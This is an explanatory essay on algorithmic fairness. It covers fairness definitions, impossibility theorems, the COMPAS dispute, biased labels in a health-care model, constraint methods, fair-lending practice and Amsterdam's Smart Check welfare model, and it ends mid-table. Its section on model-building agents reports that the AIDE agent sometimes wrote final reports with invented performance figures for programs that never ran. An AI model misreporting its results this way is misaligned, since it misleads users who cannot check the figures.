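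Calibration within groups requires the model's score, S, to be calibrated for each group separately:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, G=B) = s$$

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, defend this condition by arguing that scores should match the probabilities they are supposed to represent. If a score of 0.8 corresponded to different repayment rates in the two groups, decision-makers would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group.

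The table of the lender's decisions contains no scores, so it can't show whether the model is calibrated. Suppose that the threshold is 0.7 and the model gives only two scores in each group:

| | Score of approved applicants | Score of refused applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| Group B | 0.82 | 0.18 |

Apart from rounding, each score equals the share of applicants with that score who would repay, so the model is calibrated in both groups. It still fails predictive parity, because the approved members of group B have scores closer to the threshold.

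*A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) treats several of these measures as special cases of equality of opportunity. On that reading, the measures differ in which people they treat as equally deserving: everyone, those with the same outcome, or those with the same decision.

All four measures are comparative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* distinguishes the complaint that someone was treated worse than others from the complaint that they were not treated as they should have been. The lender refuses 72 applicants who would repay, and all of them can make the second complaint even though the model satisfies equalised odds. A lender with unequal error rates could equalise them without helping anyone, by making more mistakes about the better-served group.

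### Definitions that start from one person

*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) proposed individual fairness, the principle that people who are similar with respect to a task should receive similar treatment. For a yes-or-no decision, it requires

$$|M(x) - M(y)| \le d(x, y)$$

for every two applicants x and y. M is an applicant's chance of approval, and d is the distance between the applicants on a scale from 0 to 1. If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their chances of approval may differ by at most five percentage points. An ordinary threshold breaks this rule. With a threshold of 0.7, an applicant who scores 0.701 is certain to get the loan and one who scores 0.699 is certain not to. The lender would have to hold a lottery near the threshold, with odds that rise gradually with the score.

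*The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) says individual fairness is close to Aristotle's "justice as consistency", but applying it requires somebody to define the distance between people. Suppose two applicants differ only in that one spent three years out of work raising a child. Whether they are similar is itself a question about fairness that can't be answered from the formula. Individual fairness also permits unequal approval rates. If members of group B usually have lower incomes and the distance takes income into account, the lender can treat similar people alike and still approve a smaller share of group B.

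Counterfactual fairness concerns causes. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. For an applicant in group A with data x, this requires

$$P(D_{G \leftarrow A}=1 \mid x, G=A) = P(D_{G \leftarrow B}=1 \mid x, G=A)$$

The arrow stands for setting the person's group and letting the consequences follow, while background factors that don't depend on the group stay fixed. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a 27-year-old man who earns 65,000 and has a 60% chance of a loan. Changing only the gender on his form wouldn't show whether his chance would still be 60% if he were a woman, because gender can also influence income and other facts about him.

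Under counterfactual fairness, a decision about a person is fair if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. To test this, an analyst needs a causal model, which specifies which facts influence which others and how strongly. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the definition, argues that purely statistical criteria can't address how unfairness comes about. But nobody ever observes the counterfactual person, so two analysts who disagree about whether gender affects income can reach opposite verdicts on the same lender.

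### Why the group measures conflict

The conflict follows from counting people. Let p be a group's base rate, which here is the share who would repay. TPR is the true positive rate (the approval rate among people who would repay), FPR is the false positive rate, and PPV is the positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. In a group of N people, the lender makes N × p × TPR good loans and N × (1 − p) × FPR bad ones. The ratio of bad loans to good ones is also (1 − PPV)/PPV. Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives an identity that Chouldechova published in a slightly different form:

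$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times TPR$$

For group A this is 4 × 1/12 × 0.9 = 0.3, and for group B it is 1.5 × 2/9 × 0.9 = 0.3.

If the lender wants its loans to group B to be as safe as those to group A, while still approving 90% of the people who would repay, the middle term for group B must fall to 1/12. Group B's false positive rate must then fall to 1.5 × 1/12 × 0.9, or about 11%. The lender would approve 18 of the 160 people in group B who would not repay, instead of 48, while group A's rate stayed at 30%. This would make the predictive values equal but the error rates unequal. Whatever predictive value the groups share, the false positive rate divided by the true positive rate is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times as high in group A as in group B, so the two groups can't have the same pair of error rates.

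Predictive parity and equalised odds generally can't both hold when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, but the identity allows one exception. A lender so cautious that it makes no bad loans has a predictive value of 100% and a false positive rate of zero in every group, so it can satisfy both measures while refusing many good borrowers.

In a related theorem, Kleinberg and colleagues proved that scores can meet three conditions at once only if base rates are equal across groups or prediction is perfect. The first condition is calibration within groups. The other two, called "balance" conditions, require the two groups to have the same average score among people who would repay, and also among people who would not.

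The reason takes a few lines. In a calibrated model, a group's average score equals its base rate. If x is the average score of those who would repay and y is the average score of those who would not, then

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y = p, \quad \text{so} \quad y = \frac{p}{1-p}\,(1-x)$$

For group A, y = 4(1 − x), and for group B, y = 1.5(1 − x). The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x = 1 and y = 0, that is, if prediction is perfect. In the two-score model above, the average score of people who would repay is 0.87 in group A and 0.75 in group B. For people who would not repay, the averages are 0.53 and 0.37. The theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

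Demographic parity conflicts with equalised odds too. A group's approval rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, which for this lender is 0.3 + 0.6p. If the groups' base rates differ, equal error rates produce equal approval rates only if TPR equals FPR, in which case the model can't tell good borrowers from bad ones.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites a proof that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. But calibration and equal error rates can both hold at a single threshold, as they do in the two-score example. They conflict if the error rates must be equal at every threshold.

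### What the theorems leave open

Reducing one gap does not always widen another. Suppose the lender's model had started out worse for group B, approving 80% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would not. Better data on group B then brings these rates to the present 90% and 30%, while group A's figures stay the same.

| Gap between groups A and B, in percentage points | Before | After |
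|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 14 | 12 |
| True positive rate | 10 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 10 | 0 |
| Predictive value | 17.3 | 10.5 |

All four gaps shrink, because the lender now makes fewer mistakes about group B.

The theorems also concern exact equality, but in practice a small difference may be acceptable. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) used a grid of one-point steps to count the combinations of base rates, error rates and predictive values that satisfy the identity. They found 3,640 combinations when no difference was allowed between groups and 199,314 when differences of up to 10 points were allowed. A tolerance of five points still left many combinations when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

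The base rates of the lender's two groups differ by exactly 20 points, but a better model could still keep the groups' error rates and predictive values within five points of each other. For example, it might approve 85% of good borrowers and 15% of bad ones in group A, and 90% and 10% in group B, which would give predictive values of 95.8% and 93.1%. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, which they also proved in an approximate version. As the tolerance shrinks towards zero, either the groups' base rates must become nearly equal or the predictions must become nearly perfect.

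Bell and colleagues also searched five real datasets for selections of people that kept all three measures close between groups. In loan data from Taiwan, where men's and women's default rates differed by 3.3 points, they found such a selection for every number of people they chose to select. For a German exam in Ukraine, where the rates for rural and urban pupils differed by 18.4 points, they found none. Because the search used the actual outcomes, it shows that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it from what is known beforehand.

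Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, adjusted the outputs of models and improved demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive parity at the same time, with little loss of performance. So a lender that claims its own gaps are unavoidable has to show that no available model does better, rather than cite the impossibility theorems as proof.

### The COMPAS dispute

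In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, the risk-scoring tool used in US courts, was biased against black defendants. It had obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts a score of 5 or more out of 10 as higher risk and gives these results:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
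|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% |
| Scored higher risk, among those not rearrested | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| Scored low risk, among those rearrested | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Rearrested, among those scored higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the two middle rows, which show that COMPAS fails equalised odds by a wide margin. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that the tool satisfies predictive parity, which the last row roughly supports. Other researchers found the scores well calibrated for both races.

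Both sides' figures were correct, and the identity connects them. If white defendants had had the same predictive value and false negative rate as black defendants, the difference in base rates alone would have made their false positive rate 27%, compared with 45% for black defendants. Choosing another cut-off doesn't remove the problem, since Chouldechova also found large differences in error rates at a cut-off of 7.

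*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a processing mistake in ProPublica's data had raised the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the predictive values substantially but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main comparison still holds.

Northpointe and ProPublica disagreed about whose question matters. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to be arrested again, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know how likely she is to get a high score anyway. ProPublica answered Northpointe by taking the defendants' side, especially that of people wrongly classified as future criminals.

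In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues for calibration with an example in which people in two rooms each hold a biased coin. In one room, half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half land heads 10% of the time. In the other, the figures are 60% and 40%. A predictor that knows every coin's bias and predicts heads whenever heads is more likely seems perfectly fair. Yet among people whose coins land tails, it wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second, so unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. The example is less persuasive for courts and banks, because past injustice may have shaped people's arrest records and incomes, but it didn't shape the coins' biases.

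*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests choosing a fairness measure according to how the model will be used. Equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads only to a second look, while equal false positive rates matter more when the consequence is detention. A doctor who applies one threshold to a clinical score needs the score to be calibrated. This approach seems more sensible than looking for one correct definition, but someone still has to decide which mistake is worse. Public opinion won't easily settle that, because *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found that people's judgements also depend on what they believe caused a difference between groups.

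### When the label is wrong

ProPublica and Northpointe both treated a new arrest as the outcome, so neither side's figures show how well COMPAS predicts crime itself. A defendant with a high score who commits a crime without being caught counts as a false positive. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) points out that police tend to concentrate on poorer neighbourhoods, which biases US crime data against black people.

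Faulty labels can make an unfair model pass a fairness test. Suppose the lender recorded 40 members of group B as defaulters because they paid late, although they eventually repaid everything, and it made no such mistakes with group A. If the model approves 30% of these people, the same rate as for other recorded defaulters, it approves 12 of them. Group B then has 280 people who would repay, and the model approves 228 of them, or 81%, although the rate calculated from the records is still 90% for both groups.

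A well-documented case comes from US health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial model that helps choose patients for a programme of extra care, such as attention from dedicated nurses. The hospital they worked with automatically identified patients scoring in the top 3% for enrolment and asked doctors to consider others in the top 45%. The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the model was trained to predict their medical costs for the next year.

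The model was well calibrated for cost. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But at the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions, because of unequal access to care and differences in how the health system treated them. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' needs, even though the model didn't use race.

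Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained new models with the same data and method but different labels. The top-scoring group was 14.1% Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% Black when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

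Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, describe the original model as "competently predicting the wrong thing". They attribute the rise to 46.5% to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but that figure comes from the simulation. Changing the label had a smaller but still large effect. The manufacturer confirmed the problem in its own data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

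Enforcing a fairness measure against the cost label would not have been a reliable fix, since the model was already calibrated for cost. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports a lending simulation with biased labels in which every fairness constraint failed because it relied on those labels. Leaving out group membership worked, but only because nothing else in the simulated data depended on it.

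Using cost to stand in for need is also a problem under demographic parity, even though its formula contains no outcome. If the hospital had selected equal shares of Black and White patients by predicted cost, it would still have chosen the most expensive patients of each race, who are not always the sickest. The person-based definitions have the same problem. A distance may count two patients as similar because they cost the same, even if one is sicker, and a causal model may correctly describe what influences cost without describing need.

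Finding a fault in a label requires a second record of what the label is supposed to measure. Obermeyer and colleagues had diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare cost with illness. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that identified the less biased label from only 1,024 patients, but it also compared cost with recorded illness. In hiring, *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites a 2026 study by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced data seemed to produce parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10%.

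## How fairness constraints are imposed, and what they change

A lender that wants to shrink a gap between groups A and B can reweight the cases in the training data, add a fairness condition to the training objective, or adjust the thresholds of a finished model. All three methods require records of who belongs to which group. To adjust thresholds, the lender also needs to know each new applicant's group.

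### Reweighting the training data

Reweighting gives some past borrowers more influence on the model than others. Kamiran and Calders published the standard method in 2012. It chooses weights that remove any statistical connection between group and outcome in the training data. For group g and outcome y, the weight is

$$w(g,y) = \frac{P(G=g)\,P(Y=y)}{P(G=g,\,Y=y)}$$

The numerator is the share of cases there would be if group and outcome were unrelated, and the denominator is the actual share. Suppose the lender trains on 1,000 past borrowers with the same make-up as its applicants:

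| | Actual number | Number if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 480 | 432 | 0.9 |
| Group A, defaulted | 120 | 168 | 1.4 |
| Group B, repaid | 240 | 288 | 1.2 |
| Group B, defaulted | 160 | 112 | 0.7 |

In the weighted data, 72% of each group repays. Any training procedure that accepts weights can use them, so the method is easy to add to an existing system. The city of Amsterdam used it on a welfare model.

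Equal repayment rates in the training data don't guarantee equal approval rates in the finished model. If members of group B have lower incomes and income still predicts repayment, the model will approve fewer of them. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) tested reweighting on four datasets and found that it often left substantial gaps.

### Constraining the training objective

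A developer can instead put the limit on the gap into the training problem itself. For two groups and demographic parity (equal approval rates), the problem is

$$\min_{h}\ \text{error}(h) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \big|P(h=1 \mid G=A) - P(h=1 \mid G=B)\big| \le \varepsilon$$

Here h is the model, h = 1 means approval, and ε is the tolerance. With ε = 0.02, the lender wants the most accurate model whose approval rates differ by at most two percentage points.

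Ordinary training software can't solve this directly, because it adds up mistakes one case at a time, while the gap is a property of whole groups. The reductions method of Agarwal and colleagues gets around this by turning the constraint into a price. In simplified form, it combines error and gap into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

$$L(h,\lambda) = \text{error}(h) + \lambda\,\big(\text{gap}(h) - \varepsilon\big)$$

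The method treats this as a game between two players. One chooses the model to minimize L, and the other chooses the penalty weight λ, which can't be negative, to maximize L. If the gap exceeds the tolerance, the second player gains by raising λ, which gives the first a reason to shrink the gap. If the gap is within the tolerance, the best λ is zero and only error affects L. When neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, the first has found the most accurate solution that meets the constraint.

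To let ordinary software play the first player's part, the method spreads the price over individual decisions:

1. Train a model with no charges.
2. Compare the approval rates. If group A's is too high, add a charge for approving its members and a discount for approving members of group B.
3. Give each training case a cost for approval and a cost for refusal, which combine the usual penalty for a mistake with the charge or discount. Retrain the model on these costs.
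4. Adjust the charges according to the new model's gap, retrain, and keep every model.
5. Stop when neither player could gain more than a small preset amount. The final classifier picks one of the saved models at random for each applicant.

The charges have to balance over the training data. Group A makes up 60% of the lender's cases and group B 40%, so a charge of 0.2 in group A goes with a discount of 0.3 in group B. Suppose each mistake costs 1, so that without charges the model approves anyone whose probability of repayment, q, is above 0.5. With the charge, approving an applicant from group A has an expected cost of (1 − q) + 0.2 and refusing has an expected cost of q, so the model approves when q is above 0.6. For group B, the discount lowers the threshold to 0.35.

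If the model's inputs include an applicant's group, the penalties act like a separate threshold for each group. Without that input, the model can only favour applicants whose other characteristics resemble those of group B, so it will also benefit some members of group A and will miss some of group B.

The random choice among models also means that two applicants with identical facts can get different answers. A lender that wants one fixed model can try a grid of penalties for violating the fairness constraint and choose the model with the best trade-off. With two groups, the search covers a single number. With four groups, it covers three numbers for demographic parity and six for equalised odds (equal error rates), which Agarwal and colleagues consider too computationally demanding.

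The method can't enforce predictive parity or calibration, because those measures compare people who received the same decision or score, and the model determines who those people are. Its guarantee is also weaker for small groups. For most kinds of model, the possible violation is inversely proportional to the square root of the group's size, so a group with 100 training cases could have a violation ten times as large as a group with 10,000.

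In the paper's experiments, the reductions method matched or beat reweighting and threshold adjustment. Almost every method removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, except on Dutch census data, where error rose noticeably.

### Adjusting thresholds afterwards

Post-processing changes how the lender turns scores into decisions, without changing the trained model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* gives the standard method, which sets a threshold for each group. One threshold per group is enough for demographic parity and for equal opportunity, a weaker version of equalised odds that compares only the people who would repay.

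Equalised odds is harder to reach because lowering a group's threshold raises both its true positive rate and its false positive rate. There may be no pair of thresholds that makes both rates match across two groups, except those that approve everyone or no one. The method solves this by using two thresholds within a group, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding by lottery in between. A lottery can only make a group's predictions less accurate, so every group ends up with predictions as poor as those for the group that is hardest to predict.

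The paper estimated the cost from 301,536 US credit scores from 2003. It calculated a lender's profit under several rules, as a share of what the lender would earn with the most profitable threshold for each race:

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

These figures illustrate how the rules differ and don't forecast a real lender's losses. Partly to make the differences clearer, the paper counted a default on any of a person's accounts, which is far more common than a default on one new loan.

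Hardt, Price and Srebro argue that such costs rightly fall on the lender, which can pay for better predictions about a badly predicted group when the group's members can't. They advise investing in better features and more data first, and adjusting thresholds only when that is no longer possible.

### What equal approval rates cost the lender

As shown earlier, the imaginary lender could raise group B's approval rate from 66% to group A's 78% by approving 48 more of its members at random, of whom about 8 would repay and 40 would default. The two-score version of the model gives all 136 refused members of group B the same score, so the lender can't use it to pick those more likely to repay. The lender would then approve 55% of the people in group B who would default, against 30% in group A, so its decisions would satisfy demographic parity but no longer satisfy equalised odds.

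Better information about group B, such as records of rent payments, would help the lender choose whom to approve. Suppose it let the model approve 95% of the people in group B who would repay and only 20% of those who would not. The table compares this case with the present model and with perfect information about group B. In each case, the lender reaches parity by approving more members of group B, choosing them at random if the model can't rank them.

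| Information about group B | Correct decisions, no constraint | Correct decisions at parity | Cost of parity | Group B defaults at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 844 | 813 | 31 | 88 |
| Better | 872 | 829 | 43 | 80 |
| Perfect | 916 | 844 | 72 | 72 |

At parity, better information leads to more correct decisions and fewer defaults. But the lender also loses more by meeting the constraint, because the unconstrained model it gives up is better. Even a lender with perfect information would have to make 312 loans to a group in which 240 people would repay.

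Error-rate measures don't have this floor. In the earlier example, where the lender's model was initially worse for group B, better data closed both error-rate gaps and made 40 more decisions correct. A lender like this doesn't have to trade accuracy for equal error rates as long as its data keep improving.

### Results across datasets and training runs

No method is clearly best in experiments across many datasets. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) compared seven interventions with an unconstrained model on 44 datasets, varying the protected attribute and repeating each test five times, for a total of 5,440 models. Many interventions changed the scores by 0.01 or less. Larger improvements in fairness often came with lower accuracy, and the ranking of methods changed from one dataset to the next. How well the other features predicted group membership had an important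 influence on the results of all seven methods.

Threshold adjustment seems to help most when the initial gap is large. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* applied the method in eight evaluations. The adjustment reduced the gap in 9 of 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, and increased it in 3 of 4 cases where it started below 5. The paper presents the increases as a warning against constraining models that are already nearly fair. However, the largest increase was from 0.9 to 3.1 points, still well below the 10-point gap that researchers often accept.

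Four of the five failures on large gaps came from measuring the gap with very small groups, and they disappeared when the analysis left out groups with fewer than 30 test cases. The COMPAS test data, for example, had seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, so a single decision could determine the measured gap. The fifth failure occurred in a model of students' maths results, where the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. Its thresholds had been chosen on the same records used to train the model, which the model had memorised. With thresholds chosen on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

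The loss of accuracy varied as much as the gain in fairness. On data about law students, the gaps shrank by 96% to 97% for three types of model, but two of them lost about 15 points of accuracy while the third lost one. Part of that loss may be unrelated to fairness, because the procedure also switched to a different accuracy target when it chose the new thresholds.

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, tested whether a fairness intervention has the same effect after small changes in the data. They inferred which features might influence which others, generated realistic variants of each dataset, and searched for two variants on which the same practice had different effects. Threshold adjustment was robust in 5 of 15 combinations of dataset and model, and a related method that also tries to preserve calibration was robust in 2. Leaving gender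 out of an income model reduced the gap in true positive rates by 13 points on one variant and increased it by 9 on another. Because the software searched for failures, these counts show that counterexamples exist, but not how often the methods fail in ordinary use.

Training also involves chance, which developers control with a number called a seed. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) retrained speech-recognition models with different seeds. In one setting, two systems trained once each could differ by up to 0.30 on a normalised measure of the gap between ethnic groups because of the seed alone. On another measure, detecting a moderate difference between accents would take an estimated 94 training runs per system. These estimates are rough because they rest on only six runs, but a lender that compares two models after training each once may mistake the effect of the seed for a difference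 between the models.

A fairness procedure can give stable results but do little to make predictions fairer. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) reran one on the outputs of a vendor's early warning system with 20 seeds and got almost identical results each time. The procedure changed none of the 42,138 predictions when applied to gender, 706 for residency, and 86 or 87 for age. Afterwards, the false positive rate was still 77% for international people and 44% for domestic ones.

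### Groups outside the constraint

A fairness constraint covers only the groups named in it. Suppose a lender approves 60% of the men and 90% of the women in group A, and 90% of the men and 60% of the women in group B. If these four subgroups are the same size, the approval rate is 75% in each group and for each sex. The lender passes tests that compare group A with group B and men with women, although it approves women in group B far less often than women in group A.

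Adding a constraint for every combination solves this in theory, but it divides the data into ever smaller groups, where measurements and guarantees are weakest.

### Equality by making a group worse off

The lender could also reach demographic parity by lowering group A's approval rate to 66%. It would then refuse 72 more people in group A without helping anyone in group B. If it chose those 72 at random, about 66 of them would have repaid.

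Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) points out that the usual group measures permit it. It is hard to determine how often it happens, since researchers often report the gap without the rates for each group.

The lending data in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* show that a fairness ratio can approach parity while predicted defaults rise sharply in every group. The unconstrained model predicted default 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest income quarter as for those in the highest. After threshold adjustment, the ratio was 0.97, but the predicted default rate had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual rate of 20%. If the lender refused everyone predicted to default, low-income borrowers would be worse off than before. The new accuracy target probably explains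 part of the rise, but the study didn't separate its effect from that of the constraint.

A developer can prevent this by reporting each group's rates before and after the intervention and rejecting any change that lowers one group's rate without raising another's.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Under the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be illegal even if nobody intended the disadvantage. Such claims arise in employment, lending and housing. The firm can defend the practice as necessary for its business. According to *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), the plaintiff can then point to a less discriminatory alternative, one that would serve the firm's goals equally well with less disparate impact.

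Machine learning makes such alternatives easier to find. Rudin's Rashomon set, the many models with nearly the best possible accuracy, can include models that treat groups quite differently. A lender can train many of them and choose the one with the smallest gap between groups, without putting a fairness term in the objective. It can vary the settings of one type of model, and *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) recommends comparing different types as well. If the lender tries thousands of models, the smallest gap will be partly due to luck, so it should measure the chosen model's gap again on new data.

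There is no settled rule for how accurate the alternative has to be. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have described the standard as both "equally effective" and "approximately equally effective". A strict reading of "equally" can rule out nearly every alternative. One possible rule would require two points less disparity for every point of accuracy lost.

The search is also much harder for a plaintiff than for the lender. The lender has the trained model and its training data, and *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) points out that the straightforward methods need either the model or a large part of that data.

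### How lenders do this work

US lenders have tested their models for discrimination for decades. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about this testing. Everyone they interviewed at a lender covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Most of those who described a search for fairer alternative models used drop-one analysis, which removes one input at a time and retrains the model. A few firms built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those within 1% to 2% of the best performance.

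The methods in the research literature are mostly missing from these accounts. US law also forbids treating applicants differently because of race, and many firms take this to mean that modellers may not use race at any stage of development. On that reading, reweighting and constrained training are risky, and a separate threshold for each race is riskier still. Many firms therefore keep demographic data away from modellers, and a second team estimates applicants' race from surnames and addresses and runs the tests. One engineer said that modellers would learn only that they had to change the model, without seeing the analysis that might have helped them work out how.

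Another lender gave its modellers a tool that reports bias without revealing anyone's race, but limited how often they could run it. The lender feared that 150 runs would reveal the demographic information indirectly.

Even when the second team finds a better model, business executives decide whether to use it. Some modellers rejected an alternative that scored 0.49 on a standard performance measure because the original scored 0.50. One participant objected that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it, so they could accept a similar loss to reduce discrimination. This objection seems right, at least for firms whose rules treat such a decline as unimportant.

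Firms also test mostly for race and sex bias, although the law protects other characteristics, such as age. One institution considers a model low-risk if the gap between races in predicted default rates is no larger than the gap in past default rates. This check would miss a biased label, just as a check on predicted cost missed one in the hospital model.

Participants said they did this work mainly because regulators inspected it. Since the interviews, the US consumer finance regulator has removed disparate impact from its main rule on lending discrimination, although courts have consistently found that the underlying law covers it. The interviews therefore describe practice just before a major change in incentives.

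Outside lending, *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) describes an approach from Facebook (now Meta) that separates how a system should balance different people's interests from whether it achieves that balance. Engineers can measure whether the system achieves the balance, but choosing the balance is a policy decision that no reweighting formula or threshold will settle.

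### Agents that build models

Some AI agents now build machine learning models. A user supplies data and a description of the task, and the agent writes, runs and improves the training code. *Be Fair! Can Machine Learning Engineering Agents Adhere to Fairness Constraints?* (Richter, Stoyanovich and Schelter, 2026) tested whether two such agents, AIDE and MLZero, would meet a fairness requirement. The agents had to build models that recognise skin cancer in photographs equally well on light and dark skin.

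The researchers wrote four versions of the request. The simplest came from an imaginary dermatologist and didn't mention fairness. The next added that the model should be fair across skin tones, another specified the gap to minimise, and the most detailed also suggested methods such as reweighting. Each agent handled each version seven times. The researchers then tested the models on 656 separate images and compared the results with those of dermatologists and expert-written programs.

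The general request for fairness had little useful effect. AIDE's programs never read the column that recorded skin tone. MLZero's programs balanced cancerous against harmless cases, which has nothing to do with skin tone. When the request specified the gap, three of AIDE's seven programs measured it correctly and tried to reduce it. With the most detailed request, all seven of AIDE's programs did so, but only two of MLZero's seven reweighted by skin tone.

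None of this made the models fairer. Every agent-built model had an AUC at least 10 points below the dermatologists', and the best expert program had a far smaller gap between skin tones. For the darkest skin, the agents' models often did little better than chance. Reweighting can't fix that if the model hasn't learned to recognise cancer on dark skin. The best expert program used a dataset cleaned of duplicate and faulty images, and it selected among versions of the model based on both overall performance and the gap.

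The researchers also had to repair bugs in AIDE that stopped many of its programs from running. Before the repair, AIDE sometimes wrote a final report with invented performance figures for a program that had never run, and a dermatologist who read only the report could not have known that the figures were invented.

Both agents ran on OpenAI models from April 2025, such as GPT-4.1. Current models are much better at programming, and may well avoid the bugs and follow the detailed requests more reliably. But a user who asks only for a fair model would still leave the agent to decide which groups to compare, which gap to reduce, and how much accuracy to give up.

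## A welfare model built to be explainable and fair

From 2019, Amsterdam's welfare department developed Smart Check, a model to help decide which welfare applications to investigate, and tried to make it explainable, reliable and fair. The department chose an interpretable model, compared it with its own caseworkers, corrected a bias found in early tests, and asked welfare recipients for their opinion. It tried the model on live applications in 2023 and had stopped the trial by the end of November.

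Amsterdam had reason to be careful. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts how the national government used an algorithm to look for fraud in child care benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The article comes from a joint investigation by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

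### The aim and the model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam screen every welfare application and can send suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records, summon applicants or visit their homes. Payments may be delayed during the investigation. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser to the city.

The city intended Smart Check to take over the first screening. It wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and less bias than its caseworkers showed. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the purpose as keeping people out of debt, since people who are overpaid benefits have to repay the excess. One internal document projected that the model would spare up to 125 people a year from debt collection and save €2.4 million.

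The model was an explainable boosting machine, a type of additive model whose curves a person can read. It used 15 features, including past benefits, assets and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies for them such as postcodes. The model recommended investigating applications that scored above 0.56. One employee checked each flag, a second investigated and a third made the decision, so the model never rejected anyone itself.

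The designers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies two weaknesses in this data. The city admitted that labelling cases "investigation-worthy" involved subjective judgement, so the labels could contain caseworkers' prejudices. Also, more than half of the training cases had that label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice.

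A gap that large can make the scores far too high. Suppose half of the training cases and 7% of real applicants deserved investigation, and the two populations were otherwise alike. A score of 0.56 means odds of 0.56 to 0.44. Multiplying those odds by 7/93 corrects for the lower share among real applicants and gives a probability of about 9%. The real figure is unknown, because 7% is the share of applicants caseworkers flagged, not the share who deserved investigation, and people under investigation probably differ from other applicants in other ways too.

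### Which wrong flags to equalise

In the lending example a positive prediction gets the applicant a loan. Here it gets her investigated, so a false positive is a person wrongly flagged. These are the first model's results by nationality:

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of the whole group | 17.68% | 13.70% |
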